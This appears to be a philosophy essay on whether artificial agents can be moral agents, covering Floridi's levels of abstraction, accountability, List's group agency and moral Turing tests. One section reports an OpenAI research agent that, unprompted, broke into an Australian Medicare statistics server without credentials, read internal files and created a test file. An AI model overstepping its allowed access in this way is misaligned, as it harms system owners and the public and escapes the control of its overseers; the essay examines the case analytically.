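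For a spam filter, the function could be the percentage of messages it misfiles. Floridi considers a stricter standard, under which a single misfiled message makes the filter bad, but finds a fixed percentage more realistic for a program that is still learning. With a tolerance of 2 per cent, a filter that misfiles 15 messages in 1,000 is good and one that misfiles 30 is bad.

The result depends heavily on what the function counts. A filter that hides 15 shoe advertisements the user wanted to see gets the same score as one that hides 15 letters from her doctor. Somebody would have to decide to add an observable for the importance of each message. Floridi says human beings set the tolerance by exercising ethical judgement, so a machine can be morally good in his sense without making any moral judgements itself. He doubts that anyone could specify all the relevant observables mathematically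 for a human being, and thinks thresholds for people usually rest on some form of consensus.

Even MENACE could be morally evil on this account. If a company used it as the opponent in a computer game and it still lost after enough time to learn, Floridi would call its behaviour unethical, partly because players might overestimate their skill, whereas most people would probably call it a poor product.

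### Goals, intentions and freedom

Floridi discusses several features that his level of abstraction might wrongly leave out, including having goals. He replies that we could easily add observables for goal-directed behaviour, but artificial agents can exhibit it too, so goals would not help us tell H from W. He leaves goals out because he also wants to analyse groups and institutions, and thinks this is easier without them.

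Floridi thinks something can be a moral agent without meaning anything by its actions, wanting to perform them or being aware of performing them, though some critics disagree. In his view, such mental states do matter when we ask whether an agent is responsible. Observers have no guaranteed access to anybody's mental states, so he prefers to judge all agents, including humans, by what can be observed. He adds that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, could regard people as sources of good and harm even if those people were zombies with no inner life.

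The point about access doesn't follow from the method of abstraction, since an observable can be a feature that nobody can perceive or measure. Mental states are missing from Floridi's level because he chose to leave them out. His appeal to consequentialism is also limited, because a consequentialist can call a drought a source of harm without considering it a moral agent.

Floridi considers the debate about determinism pointless and wants to avoid it. He says that artificial agents are already free in the sense of being nondeterministic. He adds that they could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and that they could have chosen differently because they are interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptable. Nondeterminism is a weak condition for freedom. MENACE could have made a different move because the operator could have drawn a different bead, but few people would say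 that MENACE had a choice. The second condition is more demanding, but it assumes that the agent chooses, and critics may deny that machines do.

### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi takes the objection from responsibility more seriously. He concedes that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame an artificial agent, and remarks that nobody scolds the apps on their phone. He answers the objection by separating accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for something if it is the source of it and the thing is morally qualifiable. The agent can be responsible, and fittingly praised or blamed, only if it also has the right intentional states. Ordinary usage separates the terms less neatly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the concepts sometimes overlap.

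Floridi's human example is Oedipus, who killed his father despite trying not to and married his mother without meaning to. Oedipus is the source of these evils and therefore accountable for them, but Floridi does not hold him responsible. Floridi treats HAL, Dennett's example, similarly. If HAL meets the three criteria, it is accountable for the people it kills, but it would deserve blame only if it also had a mental and intentional life. Whether such a life requires consciousness is a separate dispute.

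This separation has a practical purpose. Teams build software partly from other people's components, managers influence the result, and a program that learns may change after its release. Floridi thinks the search for an accountable human sometimes fails for these reasons, and that we should then be willing to name the program itself as the source. But this does not close a responsibility gap, because a program that is accountable but not responsible is still not a candidate for blame.

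Floridi proposes what he calls censure for artificial agents that do wrong. Human societies express disapproval of wrongdoers, isolate them or, at the extreme, execute them. Similarly, a program can be monitored and modified, moved to a disconnected part of the network, or deleted without a backup. He points out that antivirus software already offers similar options when it finds an infected file. If a program has many copies, we also have to decide whether to censure all of them or only the one that did wrong. Copies that have learnt from different experiences may behave differently, so one copy's failure is not always a good reason to delete the rest.

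### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents presented to the Australian parliament. The agent was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to the Medicare site.

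OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a private account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company did not send the email until 10 September, and it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the government was also considering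 whether the hack had broken Australian law.

The OpenAI agent is accountable for the break-in, in Floridi's sense, if it meets his criteria at a suitable level of abstraction. It was interactive, because it exchanged data with the servers, and it appears to have been autonomous, because it went on to a new target after the first attempt failed. The change of target does not prove that it was adaptable, because a fixed rule to try another source after a failure would have had the same result. To test for adaptability, we would need to compare its behaviour over many tasks, as we did with MENACE's tournament. If it was adaptable, it was a moral agent, since breaking into a server can cause harm, whether or not this break-in did.

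The separation fits the case in that a program was the source of the break-in, while a company answered for it. It is less clear what the company was responsible for. Floridi says engineers can be responsible for the artificial agents they design without being accountable, and compares them to parents whose grown-up son turns out to be a serial killer. But he also says nobody can be responsible for something without being accountable for it. These claims are compatible if engineers are both accountable and responsible for the design, and only the machine is accountable for what it then does.

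On that reading, OpenAI was responsible for running the agent without the usual safeguards and for reporting the incident late, but nobody was responsible for the break-in itself. This is hard to accept, because the company apologised for more than its procedural failures. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon as saying the breach itself "should not have happened". Floridi could avoid this result by naming a second source. He accepts that organisations, and systems made up of people and machines, can be agents, so OpenAI could be accountable for the break-in along with its program.

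OpenAI's response to its models resembled the mildest form of censure. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitored models in real time during tests in training, and that an alarm went off if they interacted with the internet in unintended ways. But OpenAI would have had the same reason to install an alarm if it had regarded the agent as a faulty tool. It was obvious whom the government should question once OpenAI had sent its email, so calling the agent accountable did not spare anyone a long search for a responsible human party, which is one of the benefits Floridi claims for his theory.

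### Is accountability just causation?

Critics of Floridi's separation can say that an accountable machine is merely a cause, like a storm that sinks a ship. The storm is the source of something bad, and we learn nothing more by calling it "accountable". As Floridi states the objection, artificial agents are "mere efficient causes", and calling something a moral agent without holding it responsible is empty.

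Floridi replies that this wrongly reduces all talk of what agents should and shouldn't do to talk of responsibility. Parents morally evaluate young children's behaviour before the children are old enough to be responsible for it. One might object that children are a special case because they will become responsible later, so he also cites search-and-rescue dogs. A dog that finds a missing person is playing a game and deserves no moral credit, but Floridi thinks we rightly identify it as the source of a good action and therefore as a moral agent.

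The example of the dog does not settle the matter. A handler has a good reason to reward a dog for finding someone even if the dog is only a cause of rescues, because rewards make the dog more likely to find the next person.

A better reply is that, on Floridi's theory, a cause of harm is accountable only if it is also interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Sinking the ship does not change the storm's rules, but a spam filter that has hidden an important email can learn to let similar ones through. Knowing that a source is accountable therefore gives us some idea of which remedies might work.

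A critic can accept all this and still deny that the difference between causes that learn and causes that do not is a moral one. Engineers have good reasons to treat the two differently either way. Floridi himself compares re-engineering a harmful machine to building higher banks along a river, and says that neither is a punishment. In Brey's terms, both the machine and the river could be moral factors without being moral agents.

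Finally, Floridi argues that his wider use of "moral agent" has practical advantages. He fears that if people tie moral agency to responsibility, they will see no need to do anything about a harmful machine that is not responsible. But people build flood defences without thinking that the river is responsible or a moral agent. The need to correct or delete a harmful program is therefore not enough to show that the program is a moral agent.

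## What does autonomy at only one level of description establish?

In Floridi's theory, a program that follows one fixed rule can still count as adaptable if the observer cannot see where it stores what it learns. The autonomy requirement raises a similar problem, because a system can seem to change by itself when the observer does not record what it is responding to. In Floridi's example, a car seems to speed up by itself if we record its speed but not the position of its accelerator.

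### Leaving out the inputs

We can make almost anything look autonomous in this way. Let s be the state of a system, i an input from its environment, and T the rule that gives the next state:

s′ = T(s, i)

If we observe both the state s and the input i, the change from s to s′ is a response to i. If we then drop i from the observables, the same change still occurs, but it counts as internal because the description no longer includes the input that caused it. Every system that changes in response to an input is therefore autonomous at some level of abstraction.

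Floridi's other two criteria do not prevent this. Suppose we record everything about a car and the traffic around it except the driver. The car is interactive, because it stops for pedestrians and they wait for it. It is autonomous, because it pulls away from the kerb when nothing around it has changed. It is adaptable, because after a near miss at a junction it approaches that junction more slowly for weeks. Since it can injure people, it is a moral agent by Floridi's criterion. Floridi could reply that the agent is the car and driver together, since he accepts that people and machines can jointly form an agent. That is sensible, but we can only say it if we know about the driver, who is left out at our chosen level.

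The choice of level can also rule out moral agency. *How do we Develop Ethically Aware AI?* (Luthra, 2018), a master's thesis that largely defends Floridi and Sanders, discusses AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo could dishearten a world champion, but Luthra says it is not a moral agent because the level at which it is an agent does not include its opponent's emotions. By the same reasoning, we could stop a hospital machine from being a moral agent by leaving the patients out of our description.

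Autonomy at a level of description that leaves out inputs shows only that the cause of a change is not among the things we recorded. For example, an observer with no observable for a car's accelerator will record no stimulus when the car speeds up, even if the driver pressed the pedal. To establish that there was no stimulus, she would have to watch the pedal and see the car speed up while nobody touched it.

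Floridi and Sanders might accept this, since they defend levels as a method of analysis and agree with critics that the idea of levels in the world itself may be untenable. But then "autonomous at this level" is partly about the observer's choice of description, and we need a reason to think that choice was good.

### The designer's view

Grodzinsky and colleagues, who prefer the designer's level of description to the user's, also use it to assign responsibility. If a machine cannot modify its control table, they hold the designer fully responsible for what it does. They argue that even a machine that changes its own programming could not become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. The designer would retain strong moral responsibility even if the machine could modify its whole table, could learn and have intentions in the special senses they define, and met Floridi and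 Sanders's conditions.

This is plausible, because the designer decides what the machine may change. Suppose a firm sells a heating controller that can rewrite all its own rules, and one winter it turns off the heating in an old man's flat to save fuel. The firm could have set a minimum temperature that the controller could not change, even though the firm did not write the rule that turned the heating off.

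The designer's responsibility is a good reason not to let her use the controller's autonomy as an excuse, but it doesn't settle whether the controller is a moral agent. Responsibility is not a fixed quantity that the parties have to divide. If two burglars plan a break-in together, each can be fully responsible for it.

Tollon argues that "autonomous" is the wrong word for machines at the level of design, though it may fit how we describe them. He draws on Richard Alterman, who divides the life of a program into two stages. In the "getting ready" stage, people prepare it for its task, and in the "running" stage it works according to its design. If it meets an error, people have to take it back, fix it and start it again. Its abilities are therefore a product of both stages, which counts against calling it autonomous even while it runs. Alterman gives much of the credit for an intelligent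 system to the joint work of people and machines.

The back and forth does not show that a program lacks independence while it is running. A surgeon owes much of her skill to her teachers and may go back for training when a new technique gives her trouble, but nobody else controls her hands during an operation. Tollon's argument is better as a warning about credit and blame. He imagines a military drone that flies to a programmed location and strikes it without further human control. If civilians are there instead of terrorists, a human made the mistake, and we would not hold the drone responsible, although it was autonomous from take-off.

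Tollon expects that machines will one day set their own goals and update their own programming. His objection to calling them autonomous at the level of design would then no longer apply.

### Who chooses the level?

Johnson and Miller think the choice of level is partly a dispute about what computers should mean to us. As Luthra explains, they work in science and technology studies, which examines how social groups shape technology. When a technology is new, people have not yet settled what it is or what it is for. For example, in the 1960s Bob Moog and Don Buchla independently developed electronic synthesisers with similar components. Moog's had a keyboard, while Buchla preferred touch pads because he did not want to be limited to the twelve-note scale. Moog's version succeeded, partly because of what customers wanted.

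Johnson and Miller believe that the meaning of "artificial agent" is still unsettled in this way, so they would ask what we should make of computer systems instead of whether they really are moral agents. The people who answer that question may have something to gain from their answer. For example, a company whose program has harmed someone might prefer to say that the program made the decision. Johnson and Miller accept that levels of abstraction are useful for some purposes, but when responsibility is at stake, they want us to describe computer systems in ways that keep them tethered to the people who create and deploy them.

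Johnson and Miller's worry applies to the description of the car that leaves out its driver. But a description can be convenient for a company and still be true. If the only question were which description to adopt, Johnson and Miller could say that Floridi and Sanders's description has bad effects, but not that it is mistaken. Luthra also doubts that the effects must be bad, because treating machines as agents can draw attention to the values their designers built into them.

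In *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, Lucas (2012) argues that there are no natural levels of abstraction. He criticises Floridi and Sanders's use of their three criteria and several of their examples, and concludes that their level for moral agents is too artificial and too simple to be a natural characterisation of morality. Artificiality alone need not matter, since lines of latitude are artificial but useful to sailors. Simplicity is a more serious fault, because when people argue about a killing, they dispute what the killer knew, what he wanted and whether anyone forced him, and Floridi and Sanders's level includes none of these.

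### Can we rank levels?

Floridi and Sanders deny that an observer can choose any level of description as long as she states it. In a passage Luthra quotes from *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, they say levels are "mutually comparable and assessable". We can assess a level by how well it serves its purpose and how much it explains.

Floridi and Sanders make the comparison precise with what they call a gradient of abstractions, a set of levels with explicit relations between them. In a nested gradient, each finer level adds detail and must keep the coarser level's constraints. Suppose that in the coarser description of the car, its speed never exceeds 120 miles per hour and can rise at any time. The finer description must keep the speed limit, but it may rule out more without contradicting the coarser one, for example by adding that the speed rises on a level road only if somebody presses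 the accelerator.

Which level of description is better depends on the purpose. A pedestrian crossing the road needs to know the car's speed and can ignore the pedal. An investigator who wants to know who caused a crash needs to know about the pedal and the driver, so a level at which the car speeds up by itself is a bad one for her purpose.

This answers the charge of relativism, but it does not tell us which purpose matters for moral agency. Luthra suggests that children do not count as autonomous at a level that includes only adults, but do at a level that includes only children, and praises the method for capturing how moral agency depends on relationships. It may be useful to put a ten-year-old in charge of younger children when no adult is there, but the adults' absence doesn't improve her understanding of right and wrong. To know whether she can answer for what she does, we need a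 level that includes her abilities, whoever else is present.

Ranking levels of description by what they explain is more promising, because it depends less on what we happen to want. But we then have to consider whether humans would still count as autonomous at finer levels.

### The parity reply

Defenders of machine agency can point out that humans also seem to lose their autonomy when we describe them in enough detail. Suppose we describe a woman neuron by neuron. Each neuron fires when the signals it receives from other neurons or from her sense organs reach a threshold, and nothing in the description is a choice. If a machine is not a moral agent because its autonomy disappears at the designer's level, the woman does not seem to be one either.

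In Floridi's terms, this is not quite right. One neuron can set off another without any new stimulus from outside, so her brain as a whole is still autonomous in his weak sense. But she may lose adaptability. Experience changes the strength of the connections between her neurons, but at this level those strengths are part of her state, and the rules by which they change may stay the same. She would then not be an agent at that level, just as MENACE, the matchbox machine, is not an agent when we can see its beads.

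If human beings are agents, the reply shows that a system can be an agent even if its agency disappears at some finer level of description. It does not show that any machine is an agent, because our reasons for describing people at a coarser level might not apply to it.

The comparison with human neurons also does not show that the car is autonomous. The woman's neurons are part of her, so adding them to the description gives more detail about how she decides. Adding the accelerator shows that somebody else controls the car. Similar discoveries can undermine the judgment that a person acted autonomously. A witness who sees B attack someone may think that B chose to, but she should change her mind if she learns that A had drugged B into a rage. She need not change it if she learns only that B's neurons were firing.

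Finding a mechanism inside a system is therefore different from finding a controller outside it. The parity reply applies to a machine's table because the table is an internal mechanism. The machine's designer is external, and whether having had a designer makes a machine unfree is a separate question.

### The intentional stance and real patterns

Daniel Dennett's work suggests a reason for describing the woman in terms of beliefs and desires. He distinguishes three stances we can take towards a system. We take the physical stance when we predict a chess computer's next move from the voltages in its circuits, and the design stance when we predict it from how its program is meant to work. We take the intentional stance when we treat the computer as a rational agent that wants to win, and so expect it to protect its queen if the queen is under attack.

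For Dennett, a system is an intentional system if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. Volcanoes do not qualify, because we can predict them better with physics. Floridi and Sanders say we can express Dennett's three stances as three levels of abstraction. They object that Dennett, like others with similar schemes, gives explanation a privileged role without defending the accompanying assumptions about what exists.

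One might also worry that usefulness depends on how much the user knows. Someone who doesn't know how a thermostat works may find it useful to say that the thermostat wants the room to be warm, while an engineer doesn't need to.

Dennett addressed this worry in "Real Patterns" (1991). Suppose a picture consists of 900 dots in alternating black and white bands, except that nine dots are the wrong colour. Describing the bands and listing the nine exceptions is shorter than listing the colour of every dot. Dennett says that a pattern is real if such a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone has noticed it. If the dots were coloured at random, there would usually be no shorter description.

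An earlier example of his shows why complete physical knowledge might not be enough. In it, Martians can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares by telephone. But if they don't realise that many other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. The car is different, because someone who knows about the accelerator misses nothing when she stops saying that the car speeds up by itself.

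In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List thinks that being interpretable as an agent is only evidence of being one. On his account, an agent must actually have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. He argues that if we cannot explain something's behaviour without treating it as such an agent, we are provisionally justified in believing that it is one, just as physicists are in believing in electromagnetic fields. The justification is provisional in both cases because a better theory might not need the agent or the field.

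### Alternative possibilities in a deterministic world

In *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), List extends this approach to the ability to do otherwise. He argues that people can have more than one option even if physics is deterministic, with only one possible successor to each complete physical state of the world.

Suppose a man finds a wallet and has not decided what to do with it. Let A be his psychological state, which includes his beliefs and desires. Many physical states could realise A, and two of them, x₁ and x₂, differ only in the timing of a few nerve impulses. The laws of physics lead from x₁ to y₁, in which he returns the wallet, and from x₂ to y₂, in which he keeps it. If R is returning the wallet and K is keeping it, we have:

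Physical level: x₁ → y₁ and x₂ → y₂

Psychological level: A → R or A → K

Each physical state has one successor, but A has two possible successors. List holds that "could have done otherwise" is a claim about the psychological level, so the man could have kept the wallet if K was also possible given A.

A critic will object that the man was in state x₁, so he could only return the wallet. On this view, A leaves both options open only because it omits the timing of the impulses, just as the car's speed seems to rise by itself only because we omit the pedal. List replies that the critic mixes two levels. Choosing and acting are not physical concepts, and psychology would still need them if we knew every physical detail.

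The argument then depends on whether the psychological level is indispensable, because leaving out detail is always enough to make several next states possible. Captures look random to someone who sees only the columns of a chessboard, but that does not make them free choices. Even at an indispensable level, having several possible next states is not enough for free will. Meteorologists need to talk about storms as well as molecules, and may give a storm a 60 per cent chance of turning north, but the storm does not choose its course. List's account of free will therefore also requires intentional agency and control over one's actions.

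The same reasoning could apply to machines. Many language-model programs use random numbers to select their output. If our description leaves those numbers out, the travel-booking program from the previous section can have two bookings open to it, even if the computer running it is deterministic. Whether these are options in List's sense depends on whether we need to attribute goals and beliefs to the program.

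### Corporations as a test case

List compares AI systems with organised groups such as companies and states. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that seek profit, and List regards such agents as real. The comparison is useful because we can often learn a lot about a company's parts, for example by interviewing its directors and reading its minutes. If we still need to describe the company as an agent, it is not because we lack access to its parts.

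Suppose three directors of a ferry company have to decide whether a ship should sail. They vote separately on the weather, the ship and the crew, and the company's rule is to sail if all three pass.

| | Is the weather safe? | Is the ship sound? | Is the crew fit? | Should the ship sail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
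| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ship sails even though every director thinks it should not. List cites formal results showing that a group's attitudes can depend on its members' attitudes in complicated ways, and that in extreme cases a group holds a view none of its members share.

Someone who knows all the directors' opinions and the voting rule can still work out that the ship will sail, so the description of the company isn't needed to predict the outcome. But that description also covers other cases. If a new director joins and the majorities stay the same, the company will again send the ship out because it takes the weather, ship and crew to be safe. As with the stockbroker's order, the same explanation holds for many different arrangements of the parts.

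The sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in the English Channel in 1987, which killed almost 200 people, supports part of List's case. An inquiry found that the company's safety procedures were terrible, but the law never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List, following Philip Pettit, blames this partly on the law's focus on individuals, which missed the failure of the company as a whole. Johnson and Miller fear that calling a machine an agent will hide the people behind it, but describing events in terms of individuals can also hide an organisation's part in them, as it did here.

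List thinks people can still be responsible for what a company does if they carried out its decision, authorised it or designed the organisation. The operators, owners, regulators and developers of an AI system can be responsible for similar reasons. But he thinks their combined responsibility may fall short of what we would assign to a person who had done the same thing. He also compares a system's creators to parents, whom we do not normally hold responsible for what their adult children do.

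List acknowledges that a company consists partly of people, while people usually only cause an AI system to exist and run. He therefore thinks AI systems may become even more independent of humans than companies are.

This shows at most that a program's behaviour is not just its designers' behaviour. MENACE's agency disappeared when we looked at the beads, not because we learnt what Donald Michie, who described the machine, believed or wanted. To complete the parallel with companies, List would have to show that a program's goals explain something that its code and internal states do not.

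### MENACE, a person and a large neural network

We can test a coarse description by imagining that the observer has full access to the finer level. If she could then drop the coarse description without losing anything, she was using it only because she lacked that access. Otherwise, the description does more than make up for her ignorance.

MENACE does badly on this test. Suppose five of the nine beads in its opening box are for corners. Someone who can look inside knows at once that it will start in a corner with probability 5/9. Someone who sees only its moves would need about 380 games to estimate this probability to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, and the probability would change during those games because its beads change after each one. Looking at the beads also shows why MENACE improves.

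MENACE's play still shows a modest pattern. After enough games, "MENACE avoids losing" describes it much more briefly than a list of what is in the 304 matchboxes. But the pattern is narrow. If we changed the rules so that a player who gets three in a row loses, a person who heard about the change could alter her strategy immediately, while MENACE would still tend to make its old moves until it had lost enough games to change the beads.

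A person does much better. A woman who wants to return a wallet may walk to the police station, post the wallet if the station has closed, or telephone the owner if she finds a number inside. Her neurons and muscles do different things in each case, but her belief that the wallet belongs to someone else helps explain all three. A neuroscientist with a complete record of her brain would still have reason to mention that belief. But we should be ready to withdraw such explanations when we find something like the drug that caused B's rage, because the drug would have produced the attack whatever he believed.

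Large neural networks are harder to judge. Engineers can inspect the finer level, which consists of all the network's weights, but they can rarely tell from these billions of numbers why it produced a particular answer. OpenAI had access to its model's weights, but still described the model as finding a way in when it reported the Medicare breach. This is only weak evidence that the company needed such language, since it was writing to officials who would have had little use for the weights.

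Engineers' reliance on talk of goals may also be temporary. If they learn to interpret the weights, they might find states that work much like beliefs and desires, or many unrelated shortcuts that happen to produce sensible behaviour in familiar cases. The first discovery would support describing the network as an agent, and the second would undermine it.

The note in the travel program's memory file explains why it booked a later flight after the traveller complained, but doesn't show whether the program pursues a goal. To test that, we could reword the request, rearrange the airline's website or cancel the later flight, and see whether the program still gets the traveller there without an early start. If it does so across many changes, its goal explains a range of behaviour that would look unrelated in a record of its internal states. If a slight change of wording makes it book the 5 a.m.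 flight again, "it wants to avoid early flights" only loosely summarised what it did in the cases we had seen.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency and autonomy, partly because they operate within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives" and cannot critically reflect on themselves. The Medicare breach, a year later, suggests that such boundaries can still leave a system many choices. As far as the published account shows, nobody told OpenAI's agent to break into a server. But it may have chosen the means without being able to reconsider its task. Likewise, the travel program might be able to use any available route to any destination, yet be unable to consider whether it should book the trip. List would not call it a moral agent just because it has goals, since he thinks moral agency requires more than acting on beliefs and desires.

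## Is behaving like a moral agent enough?

We could test whether the travel program has a goal by rewording its requests and cancelling flights, without looking inside it. Some philosophers propose testing for moral agency in a similar way. If behaving like a moral agent is enough to be one, a defender of the argument from equivalence can adopt behavioural equivalence as the standard and check premise 2 by watching what the machine does.

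### The moral Turing test

Allen, Varner and Zinser described the best-known test of this kind in their 2000 paper. In Turing's original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. In the moral Turing test, the questions are about morality. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* that Allen and his co-authors suggested a machine that passed would count as morally intelligent by some definitions.

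Allen, Varner and Zinser saw two difficulties with the test. The first is that it favours those who can explain their actions, although a person can act well without being able to say why. They therefore considered giving the judge descriptions of what a human and a machine had done, with identifying details removed. The second difficulty is that a judge might recognise the machine because it behaves better than people do. A machine that never told a self-serving lie could fail for that reason.

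In their comparative version, the judge says which of the two is less moral instead of guessing which is the machine. The machine passes if judges do not pick it significantly more often than they pick the human.

Even this bar may be too low, as Allen and his co-authors acknowledged. People often behave badly, and we would probably want better from a machine that makes important decisions. Good actions can also make up for terrible ones in the scoring. Suppose judges compare 100 pairs of actions and think the human did worse in 60 and the machine in 40. The machine passes, even if ten of those 40 actions were betrayals that hardly any human would commit.

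The comparative test is also wrong for the argument from equivalence, because it measures how well something behaves rather than whether it is a moral agent. Murderers would do badly even though they are moral agents. A vending machine that always gives the right change would do better than a dishonest shopkeeper, but that doesn't make it a moral agent. Passing the test also doesn't make a machine equivalent to a human being, since it can pass by differing from people in ways the judges like.

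Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, reject imitation as a basis for evaluating machines, even when the judge considers actions as well as words. They argue that a machine could pass such a test by deceiving the judge or despite reasoning badly. They prefer verification, which requires designers to build a system that explicitly represents the norms it applies and whose decisions can be inspected. Suppose a hospital robot leaves a patient's medicine alone when another patient asks for it. We couldn't tell from its conduct whether it followed a rule against taking other people's medicine or failed to see the bottle, but with verification we could check how it made the decision.

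This is sensible advice for a hospital buying a robot, but it does not give us another standard of equivalence. Humans don't come with a list of norms that others can inspect, so a machine that meets Arnold and Scheutz's standard differs in that respect from every moral agent we know. The moral Turing test still has defenders, including Bohn in *The Moral Turing Test*.

Parthemore and Whitby (2013), in *When is any agent a moral agent?*, doubt that any single pass-or-fail test for moral agency is adequate. They take a moral agent to be one that others can appropriately hold responsible, and propose mapping the nature and extent of its agency with tools from conceptual spaces theory, which represents concepts as regions in a space. Colours, for example, can be placed in a space with dimensions for hue, brightness and saturation. On a similar map of moral agency, a ten-year-old might be close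 to an adult in her grasp of rules but far from one in self-control. Such a map describes her better than a pass or a fail would, but somebody still has to choose the dimensions and decide where on the map it becomes fair to blame her.

### Is behaviour all we have to go on?

The philosopher John Danaher offers a more ambitious defence of behavioural standards in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020). His view, which he calls ethical behaviourism, is that if a robot behaves roughly like beings we agree have moral status, we should give the robot the same status.

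Danaher's claim is about how we find out whether a being has a mind or moral status. He does not claim that having a mind consists in behaving in certain ways, and he can accept that a being has moral status because it can suffer or has interests. But nobody has ever observed another person's pain. We believe that other people feel pain because they wince, cry out and avoid what hurt them, and people accepted this evidence long before they knew about neurons. Consistency seems to require us to accept the same evidence from a robot, without demanding further proof that we have never demanded from humans.

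One reply is that we know more about our neighbours than how they behave. They have bodies like ours and grew up as we did, so it is reasonable to think that similar conduct has similar causes. Language models lack this background. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that both Descartes and Turing treated conversation as important evidence of thought. Until recently, no machine could keep up a varied conversation, so in practice fluent language came only from people. Freire and colleagues argue that language models have broken this link, and that we tend to perceive a mind behind their text much as we see faces in clouds. The tendency is so strong that, in a classic experiment they describe, people who watched an animation of moving triangles and circles saw a story of pursuit, fear and escape.

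A person's behavior may therefore be better evidence of her mental states than the same behavior would be of a machine's. This does not refute Danaher, because a robot that behaved like a friend for 20 years, in many different circumstances, would give us much more evidence than a few paragraphs of fluent text.

Danaher proposed his view for moral status, which concerns what others owe the robot. It is less clear whether the view also applies to moral agency. In one way it suits agency better, because pain is private, while people give reasons, keep promises and adjust principles to unusual cases in front of each other. Behaviour is good evidence of at least the first two features in Brey's definition, moral reasoning and being a fit object of moral expectations.

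Responsibility is harder to judge by behaviour. A blood test that shows B was drugged can change our minds about whether he is responsible for his attack, even though his behaviour looks no different. Courts ask about threats, seizures and sleepwalking for the same reason. An ethical behaviourist can count a blood test as observable evidence, but then he should also count what engineers can learn about how a machine works and how it was trained.

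Mistaking a machine for a moral patient also has different consequences from mistaking it for a moral agent. If we treat a robot that feels nothing as if it could suffer, we waste some kindness. If we treat it as responsible when it is not, we may excuse the people who built it, the outcome that worries Johnson and Miller. To be cautious, we might therefore accept weak evidence that a machine is a moral patient but require strong evidence that it is a moral agent.

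### Block's machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the standard counterexample to the claim that the right behaviour guarantees a mind. Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. The list is finite because people can type only so fast. When a judge types a first remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth. It repeats this until the hour is up.

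The machine would pass Turing's test, but Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers.

The machine would also pass the moral Turing test. Suppose the judge asks whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient. The machine prints a thoughtful answer, and if the judge adds that the patient has asked for the truth, it prints a different one. The programmers weighed the patient's wishes when they wrote the list. The machine only matches one string of letters with another, though it seems to have weighed those wishes itself.

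If O contains everything a system types in conversations of up to an hour, Block's machine and a thoughtful person can be in the same class. The person is a moral agent and the machine apparently is not, so premise 3 is false for that O. A longer test would not solve the problem, because Block could imagine a machine with a longer list.

Nobody could build the machine. Suppose a judge can choose from 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, and a conversation has 30 turns. The list must then cover

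1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰

conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. This does not rescue the claim that behaviour guarantees moral agency, since a guarantee has to hold in imaginary cases too. But it does help Danaher, who needs only the claim that behaviour is good evidence. Any machine that we can actually build and that does well in long, varied conversations must be doing something more economical than looking up whole conversations.

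Still, the example counts against the idea that behaviour is the only evidence that matters. After talking to the machine for an hour, we would reasonably think it understood us. If somebody then opened it and showed us the list, we should change our minds, even though its behaviour had not changed.

Real systems can also partly resemble Block's machine. A language model cannot store every conversation, but its training data may include a particular question and many people's answers to it. The trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, appears in many textbooks and web pages. A good answer to it is therefore much weaker evidence of moral reasoning than a good answer to a problem nobody has posed before.

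### What judges think of language models' answers

Aharoni and colleagues ran what they believed was the first systematic trial of both versions of the moral Turing test. They asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why ten acts were or were not wrong, and chose the best answer for each act. Five were moral transgressions, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five broke conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers kept its first answer to each one.

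The analysis covered 286 American adults, who first compared the ten pairs of answers without knowing that a machine had written any of them. Only seven guessed that some came from AI. Participants preferred GPT-4's answers on seven of ten questions, including which author was more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent, and had no clear preference on compassion, bias and emotion. By Allen, Varner and Zinser's criterion, GPT-4 passed the comparative test. But averaged over the ten questions, a typical participant chose GPT-4's answer in only 1.4 more of the ten pairs than the student's.

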